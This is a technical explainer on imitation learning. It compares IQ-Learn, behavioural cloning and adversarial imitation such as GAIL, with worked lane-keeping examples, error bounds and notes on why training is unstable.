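# Inverse soft-Q learning: recovering a policy and a reward from demonstrations, and how it compares with behavioural cloning

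## The problem and the quantities it is stated in

Inverse soft-Q learning, or IQ-Learn, is a method of imitation learning, in which a program learns a skill from records of an expert performing it. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced it in *IQ-Learn* (2021). The method trains a single function, Q, and recovers from it both a policy, which is a rule for acting, and a reward, which is an estimate of what the expert was trying to achieve. Two better-known methods also learn a policy from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions much as a classifier learns labels. Adversarial imitation learning trains a reward model to tell expert from learner, while the learner trains to score well under that model. Someone with a small set of demonstrations has to choose among these methods, which share most of their vocabulary.

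Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that has only sample trajectories from the expert, cannot ask for more during training, and receives no reward signal. The aim is to learn a policy that does as well as the expert, and sometimes also a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the first aim as asking how an expert solves a task and the second as asking why the expert behaves that way. A reward function is harder to recover but in principle more useful, because an engineer could use it to train a new policy when the task or the surroundings change.

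### States, actions and returns

Several times a second, a driver keeping a car in its lane sees where the car is and either holds the wheel, steers a little left, or steers a little right. This task can be described as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s (here, position across the lane, heading, and speed), a set of actions a (the three steering choices), a distribution p₀ over starting states, the dynamics P(s'|s,a), which give the probability of each next state s', a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything else that affects what happens next. If it left out speed, the same steering action in what looked like the same state could move the car to different places.

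A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return on one run is the discounted sum of rewards, r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. The expected return is the average over runs. In imitation learning, a true reward may well exist, but the learner never sees it. The learner is given demonstrations, which record states and actions without rewards, and it usually isn't given the dynamics either.

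How can a learner match the expert's return without knowing what earns it? The occupancy measure makes this possible. It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Ho and Ermon leave it out, so their values are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). For example, in one long recorded drive, the car is centred and the driver holds the wheel at every step except the third, when a gust has pushed the car to the right and the driver steers left. With γ = 0.9, the pair (off-centre, steer left) has a share of 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081, and the pair (centred, hold) has the remaining 0.919. If the gust had come at the twenty-first step instead, the correction's share would have been only 0.012.

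Suppose the true reward is 1 for every centred step and 0 otherwise. The return of that drive is then 0.919 / (1 − γ) = 9.19. For any reward function, the expected return is the sum of ρ(s,a) r(s,a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. A learner whose occupancy measure ρ equals the expert's, ρ_E, therefore gets the expert's return under every reward function that depends on states and actions, even if that function is unknown. If rewards are bounded, a close match gives a similar return, but dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the difference between the two sums by 10 at γ = 0.9 and by 100 at γ = 0.99.

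The occupancy measure also determines the policy. Dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over all actions in s gives π(a|s) for every state the policy visits. But the learner has only a few samples from ρ_E. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment most of the estimated values will be exactly zero, so a learner that matched them exactly would avoid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, simply for lack of data. Practical methods instead penalise the mismatch more smoothly.

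### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning sets occupancy aside and treats the demonstrations as a labelled data set, with the state as input and the expert's action as label. Its usual loss is the average negative log-likelihood over the N recorded pairs:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

If the policy gives probability 0.84 to the action that the driver took, that pair adds 0.17 to the sum. If it gives 0.042, the pair adds 3.17. If the policy is flexible enough, minimising the loss makes it reproduce the action frequencies in the data. For example, if the driver held the wheel in eight of ten visits to a state, the policy gives that action probability 0.8 there.

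This loss does not include the next state, so it does not depend on the dynamics. Supervised learning therefore applies without change. The same omission is the usual reason for criticism, since a car that drifts off the recorded states can make further errors there, and these errors compound.

### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Without further constraints, the problem has many solutions, some of them useless. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. Such a reward gives no reason to prefer careful driving to driving into a ditch.

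Their remedy was the principle of maximum entropy: among the distributions over behaviour that fit the data, take the one that is otherwise most uncertain. In the form that matters here, the entropy of the policy becomes part of the objective. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

E_ρ[r(s,a)] + H(π), where H(π) = E_ρ[−log π(a|s)]

and E_ρ is an average weighted by the policy's occupancy measure. H(π) is then the discounted average, per step, of how spread out the policy's choices are. The inverse problem takes the expert as given and varies the reward:

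max over r of { E_ρ_E[r] − max over π of ( E_ρ[r] + H(π) ) }

The problem is to find the reward that maximises the difference between the expert's score and that of the best competing policy. The expert's score is its expected return, while the competing policy's score is its expected return plus its entropy.

Without H(π), the bracket can never exceed zero, because the expert is itself one of the possible rivals. The all-zero reward attains zero, so it always ties for the highest score. With H(π), the best rival under the all-zero reward acts uniformly at random, so that reward scores minus the largest possible entropy, which for three actions is −log 3, or about −1.10. The highest possible score is now minus the expert's own entropy. For a driver whose choices have an average entropy of 0.52, that is −0.52, and only a reward that makes the driver's actual policy the best one can reach it.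 The all-zero reward reaches it only if the driver steers uniformly at random.

The entropy term also allows for occasional mistakes in the demonstrations. Under ordinary optimality, a driver's careless twitch towards the ditch has probability zero unless the reward makes it as good as the best alternative. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the entropy bonus lets the model treat such actions as random mistakes, because every action keeps some probability. But the model treats a consistent habit as a preference, so if a driver always hugs the kerb, the recovered reward will favour staying close to it.

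Some ambiguity remains. Gleave and Toyer separate reward differences that never change the optimal policy from those that do, perhaps only in states the expert never visited. For example, demonstrations from a careful driver don't show how bad it is to drive into a ditch.

Later versions of the principle add the word "causal" to entropy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces the change to Ziebart's 2010 work and explains that a choice at time t may depend only on the states up to t, and that randomness in the environment should not count towards the entropy. Entropy computed over whole trajectories includes the uncertainty of the transitions, so it favours actions with unpredictable outcomes. On an icy road, it would raise the score of a skid because the outcome is unpredictable. H(π) above is the causal kind, since it counts only the spread of the driver's choices.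 The principle is still in use, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which adopts it on the ground that it picks the least biased explanation of the data.

### Soft values and the policy they imply

With entropy in the objective, the usual value functions of reinforcement learning acquire "soft" versions. The soft Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s, plus the discounted entropy of the policy at all later steps. The entropy of the present choice is absent because the action is already fixed. The soft value V(s) is the worth of being in s before choosing, and it does include that entropy. For the best policy the two satisfy the soft Bellman equation,

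Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

with the expectation over next states, and V has a closed form:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

The policy follows from both:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), or equally log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A one-step argument shows why. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) gives it in a slightly more general form. In a given state, we want the distribution p over actions that maximises the expected Q under p plus the entropy of p. Substituting Q = V + log π turns this sum into V minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to π, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. So the best p is π, and the maximum is V.

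Suppose the car is centred, with a ditch on its right, and Q is 2 for holding the wheel, 0 for steering left and −1 for steering right. The exponentials of these values add up to 8.76, so V = log 8.76, or about 2.17.

| Action | Q | exp Q | π | log π = Q − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 2 | 7.39 | 0.844 | −0.17 |
| Steer left | 0 | 1.00 | 0.114 | −2.17 |
| Steer right | −1 | 0.37 | 0.042 | −3.17 |

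V is larger than the largest Q because it adds the policy's entropy to its expected Q. The expected Q under this policy is 1.65 and the entropy is 0.52, which sum to 2.17. Always holding the wheel would give 2, with no entropy. Choosing at random would give an expected Q of 0.33 plus an entropy of 1.10, or 1.43.

The policy depends on the scale of the Q values as well as their order. If all three values double, the probability of holding rises from 0.84 to 0.98. Some authors control this with a temperature that multiplies the entropy. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) writes it as α and shows that V approaches the maximum of Q as α goes to zero. The formulas above set this temperature to 1. IQ-Learn uses α for something else, the scale of its penalty on the reward. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the sum in V becomes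 an integral that can seldom be computed, so a separate network is usually needed to approximate the policy.

The identity log π = Q − V connects behavioural cloning with inverse reinforcement learning. It makes the cloning loss on a single state-action pair equal to V(s) − Q(s,a). An ordinary classifier already has this form, since it outputs one number per action, and exponentiating and normalising those numbers gives the probabilities. It would be premature to call the numbers Q-values, because cloning determines only the differences between actions within a state and leaves the overall level in each state arbitrary. Adding 10 to all three Q-values in the example also raises V by 10, so the probabilities and the loss do not change.

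For Q to be a sum of future reward and entropy, its levels at neighbouring states must be related by the soft Bellman equation. Gleave and Toyer show that maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning maximises a discounted likelihood of the demonstrations, a sum of Q − V terms weighted by γᵗ, subject to Q satisfying that equation for some reward. Without the discounting and the constraint, this is the likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises. The constraint affects the result only if something limits the reward. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh using a reward that was a weighted sum of 22 features of roads and turns. IQ-Learn allows any reward but penalises large ones, and it uses the Bellman equation in reverse to compute the reward from Q.

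### Online and offline training

Fitting the levels of Q requires some knowledge of where actions lead. In online training, the learner can get this by acting in the environment and observing what follows. In offline training, it has only the recorded demonstrations. In both settings, the reward is hidden and the expert is unavailable. Behavioural cloning is an offline method, while adversarial imitation learning in its original form is an online one. IQ-Learn has a version for each setting. Garg and colleagues define offline as having no access to the environment during training, but they still run the finished policy in the environment to measure its return.

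Training the lane-keeper online means letting a partly trained policy steer, preferably in a simulator. In offline training, the only evidence about the dynamics is the next state in each recorded transition (s, a, s'), and the demonstrations contain transitions only for actions the expert took.

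## Deciding whether behavioural cloning is enough

Behavioural cloning needs neither a simulator nor a reward model, so it is the easiest method to try first. Its main weakness is that it relies on the supervised learning assumption that inputs in use will resemble those in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption because a policy's own actions determine which states come next. A small steering error by a cloned lane-keeping policy can therefore lead to further errors, a process known as compounding error.

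### How errors add up

Most of the theory assumes that a run has a fixed number of steps, T, called the horizon, and counts every step equally instead of discounting later ones. Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. An engineer can estimate ε from held-out demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell showed that the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

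This follows from comparing a clone and an expert that start in the same state and meet the same gusts. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states, so the error rate measured on the expert's states applies to the clone. Summing the chance of an error over the T steps shows that they disagree with probability at most Tε. After a disagreement the clone may end up in any state, but it can lose at most T, because there are only T steps. The expected loss is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

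If ε = 0.01 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. No policy can lose more than 100 in 100 steps, so the bound holds for any policy, however bad. To lower the bound to 1, the most a policy can lose in one step, the clone would need an ε of 0.0001. Over 1,000 steps, it would need an ε of one in a million.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more direct calculation for a clone that never recovers from an error. The probability that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it then loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With the same numbers, multiplying these two quantities and summing over all t gives an expected loss of about 37 steps. So a policy that is right 99% of the time could still lose more than a third of the run. If the clone lost only three steps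 per error, it would lose about three steps per run on average, because it makes an average of one error per run. The training loss is the same in both cases, since it does not measure what happens after an error.

### The Loop MDP, state by state

Garg and colleagues use a variant of the Loop MDP, a toy environment with three states, to illustrate the problem. A run lasts 100 steps, and the maximum total reward is 100.

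The expert starts in s₀ and takes action a₁, which leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. The learner receives a single demonstration, in which the expert reached s₁ and never entered s₂. The demonstration therefore shows the right actions for s₀ and s₁, but it doesn't show that the right action in s₂ is a₁, which leads back to s₁.

Behavioural cloning earned 54 ± 5 over five random seeds, about what one would expect if the clone earned the full reward in the half of the runs that reached s₁ and almost nothing in the half that reached s₂. A clone that chose at random in s₂ would soon have picked a₁ and escaped, so the trained network must have kept choosing a wrong action there. Online IQ-Learn earned 100 ± 0, as did SQIL, a related method that gives a reward of 1 to the expert's transitions and 0 to the learner's own.

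Garg and colleagues attribute the difference to awareness of the dynamics. But a learner can use the dynamics of s₂ only if it has some record of them, and the demonstration contains none. The online methods have to collect their own. They enter s₂ in about half of their training runs, try actions there, and eventually observe that a₁ leads to s₁. Q(s₂,a₁) then rises, because the soft Bellman equation includes γV(s₁) in it and the demonstration has already made s₁ valuable.

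An offline learner cannot do this, because with only the one demonstration, no term of its loss involves an action in s₂, and the values there are whatever the network happens to output. Garg and colleagues ran only the online version of IQ-Learn in this experiment, so the result shows the benefit of acting in the environment but is not evidence that offline IQ-Learn would do better than cloning.

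The result also depends on there being only one demonstration. Each new demonstration has an even chance of passing through s₂, so the chance that five all miss it is about 3%. Garg and colleagues expect dynamics-aware methods to keep their advantage wherever the expert stays close to an ideal path but could return to it after a small mistake, and they give lane-keeping as an example. A very good driver may make hardly any corrections, so even a large number of demonstrations could contain no data from off-centre states.

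### How many demonstrations cloning needs

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes ε as given, so it doesn't show how fast ε falls with more demonstrations, or whether another method could do better with the same data. Rajaraman and colleagues studied both questions for problems with a finite number of states, |S|, in which the right action in a given state may change from one time step to the next.

A clone that copies the expert wherever it has data can err only in states that no demonstration visited at that time step. If the expert is in a given state with probability p at some step, all n demonstrations miss that state with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The state therefore adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the error rate, and this amount is always below 1/n. Summing over states gives an error rate ε of at most about |S|/n, so Ross and Bagnell's bound on the expected loss is of order |S|T²/n. With 20 states and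 100 steps, and ignoring constants, this bound is vacuous until n exceeds 2,000.

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method has a better worst-case rate than cloning, even if it can consult the expert during training. The best-known method of that kind is DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reaches, and training continues on the enlarged data set. In the worst case, a learner that reaches an unfamiliar state has no information about what the expert would do there or where any action leads. Rajaraman and colleagues add that cloning loses no reward after a single demonstration on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound is tight. The example shows how much reward a policy with an error rate of ε can lose, but cloning would not have that error rate there.

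Knowing the dynamics does help. Rajaraman and colleagues' MIMIC-MD algorithm copies a deterministic expert in the recorded states. In other states, it uses the known dynamics to choose actions whose consequences match a second batch of demonstrations. Its loss is of the order of the smaller of |S|T^1.5/n and T√(|S|/n). In the example with 20 states, the second expression falls below T once n exceeds 20. Maximum likelihood cannot use the dynamics in this way. Every policy that copies a deterministic expert's recorded actions has the same likelihood, whatever it does elsewhere, so the cloning loss does not distinguish between a policy that would return from s₂ and one that would stay there.

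### When the horizon drops out

The T² in these results depends on learning a separate rule for each time step. A neural network normally uses the same parameters throughout a run, so what it learns at one step also applies at the others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can then have a guarantee with no dependence on T. Four conditions have to hold:

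- The policy class Π, which is the set of policies the network can represent, contains the expert's policy.
- Training minimises the log loss, the average of −log π(a|s), instead of the number of wrong actions.
- The total reward of a run lies between 0 and some R that does not grow with T. A single reward for arriving safely meets this condition, while a reward for every centred step does not.
- The complexity of the class, log|Π|, does not grow with T.

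If the expert is also deterministic, then with probability 1 − δ the clone loses at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n. For very large or infinite classes, another measure of complexity replaces log|Π|.

Ross and Bagnell add up the chances of an error at each step, which overstates the chance of any error when errors cluster in a few bad runs. Foster and colleagues' proof instead bounds q, the probability that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. The loss is then at most Rq. The log-probability of a run is the sum of log π(a|s) over its steps, plus terms for the dynamics that are the same for every policy. Minimising the log loss is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole runs. Standard theory then bounds the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of mismatch between the clone's distribution and the expert's, by 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic expert,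 q is at most four times this squared distance.

The table shows the order of the loss when some of the conditions fail. C is log|Π|, and c is the same quantity when the class covers only a single time step.

| Total reward of a run | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most R, whatever the length | RC/n | TRc/n |
| Up to 1 per step, so R = T | TC/n | T²c/n |

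Rajaraman and colleagues studied the case in the bottom right cell, so the two papers agree. If the reward is 1 per centred step, the lane-keeper belongs in the bottom left cell, and its guaranteed loss grows in proportion to T.

A guarantee that does not depend on T can still be too weak to use. For a class of a million policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 140R/n. With 20 demonstrations the bound is 7R, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than R. Guaranteeing a loss below a tenth of R takes about 1,400 demonstrations. For a small data set, the result removes a reason to expect cloning to fail on long tasks, but it does not guarantee that cloning will succeed.

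Human experts are rarely deterministic, and with a stochastic expert the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the loss then takes four times as many demonstrations, rather than the twice as many needed with a deterministic expert. If rewards accrue at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T², even with shared parameters. It grows only in proportion to T if no single action can change the expert's expected future reward by more than a fixed amount.

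Foster and colleagues also tested the theory. They trained clones with the same network architecture as the expert, so that the policy class contained the expert's policy, and rescaled rewards to keep R constant. The loss did not grow with the horizon on Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, or on the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex expert. These results support the theory when its assumptions hold, but they are weaker evidence about human demonstrations, because there is no way to guarantee that a network can represent the human's policy.

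Access to the expert during training does not always help much. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, with or without such access, loses at least an amount of order T/n. In this problem, one mistake loses at most a single step's reward if the expert takes over afterwards. They call this maximum loss the recoverability parameter, μ. DAgger's guarantee is of order μT log|Π|/n, which improves on cloning's T log|Π|/n only when μ is well below 1. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues also give examples in which consulting the expert helps greatly. In one, the expert's first action follows a rule too complex to learn from a few demonstrations, but a simple second action corrects any error in the first.

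A reader with a fixed set of demonstrations can't consult the expert, so the relevant comparison is with methods that can act in the environment without the expert, such as online IQ-Learn. Foster and colleagues note that earlier work found a better dependence on the horizon in that setting.

### Continuous actions

The guarantees above depend on the clone choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is possible with three steering choices but not with a steering angle, because the clone's angle can be close to the expert's everywhere and still almost never equal it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can bring the average distance from a smooth expert's action down to 1/n and still have an exact-match error rate of 1.

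Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small differences in the angle can lead to large errors even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. In their problems, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. Their result covers any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a "simple" policy, meaning one whose average action changes smoothly with the state and whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state. A network that outputs a mean action with fixed Gaussian noise, which is a common choice, is simple in this sense. For any such method, there is a case in which the error in use is at least of order 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the expert's states, until it reaches a ceiling set by how steep and how curved the policy may be. The factor 1.05ᵀ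 is about 130 at T = 100 and about 17,000 at T = 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but makes the other unstable, and there are too few demonstrations to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore risks destabilising the real system, in which case small errors grow exponentially.

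This argument does not depend on how the learner uses the data. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that it covers inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction, and even offline reinforcement learning in which the learner sees the true rewards. Offline IQ-Learn is therefore no escape if it returns a simple policy. What helps is a more complex policy, or better data:

- In action chunking, the policy commits to several actions at a time and carries them out without looking at the state in between.
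- A diffusion policy generates actions with a diffusion model, so its randomness can vary with the state.
- If the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough over the states, ordinary cloning avoids the problem.

In simulations on the hard example, a plain clone's error grew quickly. A diffusion policy did better, and chunking improved it further. All three eventually did worse than applying no control, which this unusual system tolerates.

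If the system is unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues show that there are cases in which no method that learns from demonstrations alone can keep its error from growing exponentially with the horizon, whatever kind of policy it returns. All these theorems concern worst cases. Foster and colleagues saw no growth with the horizon in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. A clone with continuous actions may therefore work well, but low error on held-out demonstrations is weaker evidence of this than it would be with discrete actions.

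### Experts outside the policy class

The condition that the policy class contains the expert often fails in practice. A driver may watch the mirror while the learner sees only the road ahead, or may remember a sign that is no longer in view. The network may also be too small to represent what the driver does.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how much worse a clone can be than the best policy in its class when no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. It measures the squared Hellinger distance between a policy's distribution over runs and the expert's. With unlimited demonstrations, a good method would come within a constant factor of the smallest distance in the class. For cloning with the log loss, the factor can be T or larger, where T is the number of steps in a run, even with unlimited demonstrations.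 For example, if the best policy in the class is at a distance of 0.001 and T = 100, the clone's distance may be of order 0.1.

In the worst case the factor is infinite. A policy's log loss is infinite if the policy gives probability zero to any action in the data, so one careless twitch by the driver can rule out an otherwise excellent policy. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the factor to about T by smoothing the loss. But this requires the probabilities that the expert gave to its actions, which a human demonstrator cannot supply.

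They also show that every objective that sums per-step losses has a factor of at least order T, including the objectives that online imitation methods such as DAgger use. A different kind of estimator achieves a constant factor, but it requires a min-max optimisation that is impractical to compute. For one simple family of models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can improve much on the order-T factor. Foster and colleagues did find a case where the bound does not depend on the horizon, even though the policy class does not contain the expert. This requires the best policy in the class to be close to the expert in χ²-divergence, a stricter measure that can be infinite when the Hellinger distance is small.

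Inverse reinforcement learning does not automatically solve the problem. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) presents an algorithm, STILE, that makes statistically optimal use of the demonstrations when the learner knows the dynamics and the policy class does not contain the expert's policy. It also proves that, without further assumptions, no inverse reinforcement learning method can succeed in this setting with an amount of interaction polynomial in the horizon. If a clone fails because the learner's state omits the mirror, adding the mirror is therefore a better first step than changing the algorithm.

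### A decision procedure

The first step is to train a clone with the log loss on most of the demonstrations and hold back the rest as whole runs, because steps from the same run resemble one another. If actions are discrete and the expert is consistent, the share of held-out runs in which the clone would have chosen a different action at one or more steps estimates the q in Foster and colleagues' proof. Multiplying this share by the largest acceptable or possible loss in a run gives a rough upper limit on the expected loss. The estimate is uncertain when there are few demonstrations. A clone that differs from the expert in one run in ten would still match it throughout 30 held-out runs about 4% of the time.

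The longer the task, the lower the clone's error rate per step must be. An error rate of 0.01 per step means, on average, one error in a run of 100 steps and ten in a run of 1,000. Cloning is enough if the share of bad runs is acceptable at the full length of the task. If the expert is inconsistent or the actions are continuous, exact agreement with the expert's actions is the wrong measure, and the only reliable test is to run the clone and record its return.

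If the clone does badly, the next step is to check whether more demonstrations would help, by training it on half of the data and then on all of it. If the held-out loss is still falling as data is added, collecting more demonstrations may take less work than adopting a harder method. If the loss has levelled off well above what the expert's own inconsistency would explain, the policy class probably doesn't contain the expert's policy. The remedies are a larger network or a state that includes what the expert could see and remember.

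Whether cloning is enough also depends on what happens after a mistake. If the expert could recover from it, it matters whether the demonstrations include such recoveries, because a clone can learn them only from there. In the Loop MDP, a single action would have returned the clone to s₁, but the clone failed to take it. If the expert is still available, new demonstrations that start off-centre or include disturbances may supply the missing states. If a mistake is irreversible, as when the car enters the ditch, the clone has to avoid the first error, and the share of bad runs matters more than the average error per step.

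If the demonstrations lack recoveries and nobody can record more, the choice of method depends on how expensive or dangerous it is to act in the environment. A cheap, safe simulator favours an online method, such as adversarial imitation or online IQ-Learn, which can visit the missing states and learn where actions lead from them. If practice is expensive or dangerous, behavioural cloning remains the baseline that any offline method has to beat, since both have data only on states that the expert reached. For continuous control, action chunking or a diffusion policy is also worth trying before any method that requires the learner to practise on the real system.

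## What adversarial imitation learning requires and why its training is unstable

Unlike cloning, adversarial imitation learning needs an environment to practise in and a second network for the reward. The original method of this kind is Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It starts from the inverse reinforcement learning objective and subtracts a reward regulariser ψ(r), which penalises some reward functions more than others:

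max over r, min over π of { E_ρ_E[r] − E_ρ[r] − H(π) − ψ(r) }

Apart from the penalty, only the notation is new: the minimum over π picks out the best competing policy.

Solving the problem in this order takes a complete run of reinforcement learning for every candidate reward. Ho and Ermon showed that swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the solution unchanged. The maximum over r then measures a distance d_ψ between the two occupancy measures, and the problem becomes

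min over π of { d_ψ(ρ, ρ_E) − H(π) }

The regulariser determines which distance this is. GAIL's regulariser gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and stays finite however much they differ. Up to a constant, it equals the best score a classifier can achieve at telling the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, so a neural network can estimate it from samples.

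### The GAIL procedure

The classifier is called the discriminator. Let D(s,a) be the probability it gives to a pair having come from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define D as the probability of the learner, so D and 1 − D change places in their formulas.) Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories, known as rollouts.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that increases the average of log D over the demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) over the new rollouts.
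3. Give each pair in the rollouts the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)).
4. Estimate the return that followed each action under these rewards, and make the actions with higher returns more likely. An entropy bonus with weight λ is optional. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities can move in one step.

The best possible discriminator outputs D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ). In the recorded drive with an early gust, the expert's share of the pair (off-centre, steer left) was 0.081. If the learner's share is only 0.02, D is 0.80 and the reward is 1.62. If the learner overdoes the correction and its share is 0.2, the reward falls to 0.34. When the shares are equal, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. Once the occupancy measures match everywhere, every pair the learner visits gets a reward of 0.69. The final discriminator therefore no longer separates good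 driving from bad, and someone who wants a reward as well as a policy can't simply keep it as the reward.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure with many joints, GAIL matched the expert at every data set size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's score. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm. Although GAIL generally used demonstrations efficiently, it needed about as much interaction with the simulator as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

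### Why gradient steps can miss the solution

In theory the objective is well behaved. Garg and colleagues note that, for a strongly convex regulariser, it has exactly one saddle point, which is a policy and a reward such that changing either one alone brings no improvement. The difficulty is in reaching it by gradient steps. The simplest illustration is

min over x, max over y of xy

whose solution is x = 0, y = 0. Suppose x is the amount by which the expert's share of a state-action pair exceeds the learner's, and y is the reward for that pair. Their product is then the pair's contribution to E_ρ_E[r] − E_ρ[r]. With simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1,

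new x = x − 0.1y, new y = y + 0.1x

After one step, the squared distance from the solution is (x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)². The cross terms cancel, leaving 1.01(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01.

At the starting point, x = 1 and y = 0, the learner steers left too seldom, so the reward for steering left rises and the learner does it more often. When the learner's share of left steering equals the expert's, the reward is still positive, so the learner overshoots. The reward then falls until it is negative, and the learner overshoots in the other direction. One full cycle takes about 63 steps and ends at a distance of 1.37 from the solution. After 1,000 steps the distance is about 145. A real policy's shares are bounded, so they can't grow like this, but they can keep swinging back and forth.

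Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it, since a step of size η multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². Updating x first and using the new x to update y, as GAIL does with its two networks, stops the outward drift in this example, but the point then circles the solution indefinitely. Averaging the points visited gets closer to the solution. The average over the first 63 simultaneous steps is only 0.06 away, even though the latest point is further away than the first. Adding x²/2 − y²/2 to the objective also helps, because it makes the objective curve towards the solution in both directions, so that each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.82.

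In imitation learning, the entropy bonus and the reward regulariser supply such curvature. But Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher, so they trained most of their policies without the entropy bonus. The curvature is also in terms of occupancy measures and rewards, whereas training changes the weights of two neural networks, and the objective is not guaranteed to have the same curvature in those weights.

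### What goes wrong in practice

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. Their ten tasks involved simulated walkers and a five-fingered robot hand. The demonstrations came from trained agents in eight tasks and from people in the other two. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept every twentieth state-action pair.

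Training is unstable in part because the reward for the same action changes between rounds, so the estimates of future return that guide the policy are always somewhat out of date. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, however, the cloned policy usually got worse immediately, because its first updates relied on an untrained discriminator and value network. Starting from a cloned policy gave only a very small overall gain in most environments.

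A discriminator can also become too accurate. With few demonstrations, it can memorise them and give almost every learner pair a D near zero, even when the learner drives well. If D is 0.002 for a slight error and 0.001 for a serious one, GAIL's rewards are 0.002 and 0.001, and noise in the estimated returns can hide the difference. A common alternative reward, log D − log(1 − D), gives −6.2 and −6.9, which is a larger difference.

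The usual remedy is to regularise the discriminator. Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, did almost as well. On the four easiest walking tasks, good results needed no explicit regulariser, but without one the discriminator's best learning rate was about 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The regulariser and the discriminator's learning rate have to be tuned together, and a study that varies only one of them can be misleading.

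The need for fresh rollouts is easier to reduce. Off-policy algorithms, which reuse transitions collected by earlier policies, needed far less interaction with the environment than PPO, which learns almost entirely from recent rollouts. Reuse has a theoretical drawback, because the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of old policies instead of the current one. Orsini and colleagues nevertheless got the best results by keeping as many old transitions as possible for the discriminator.

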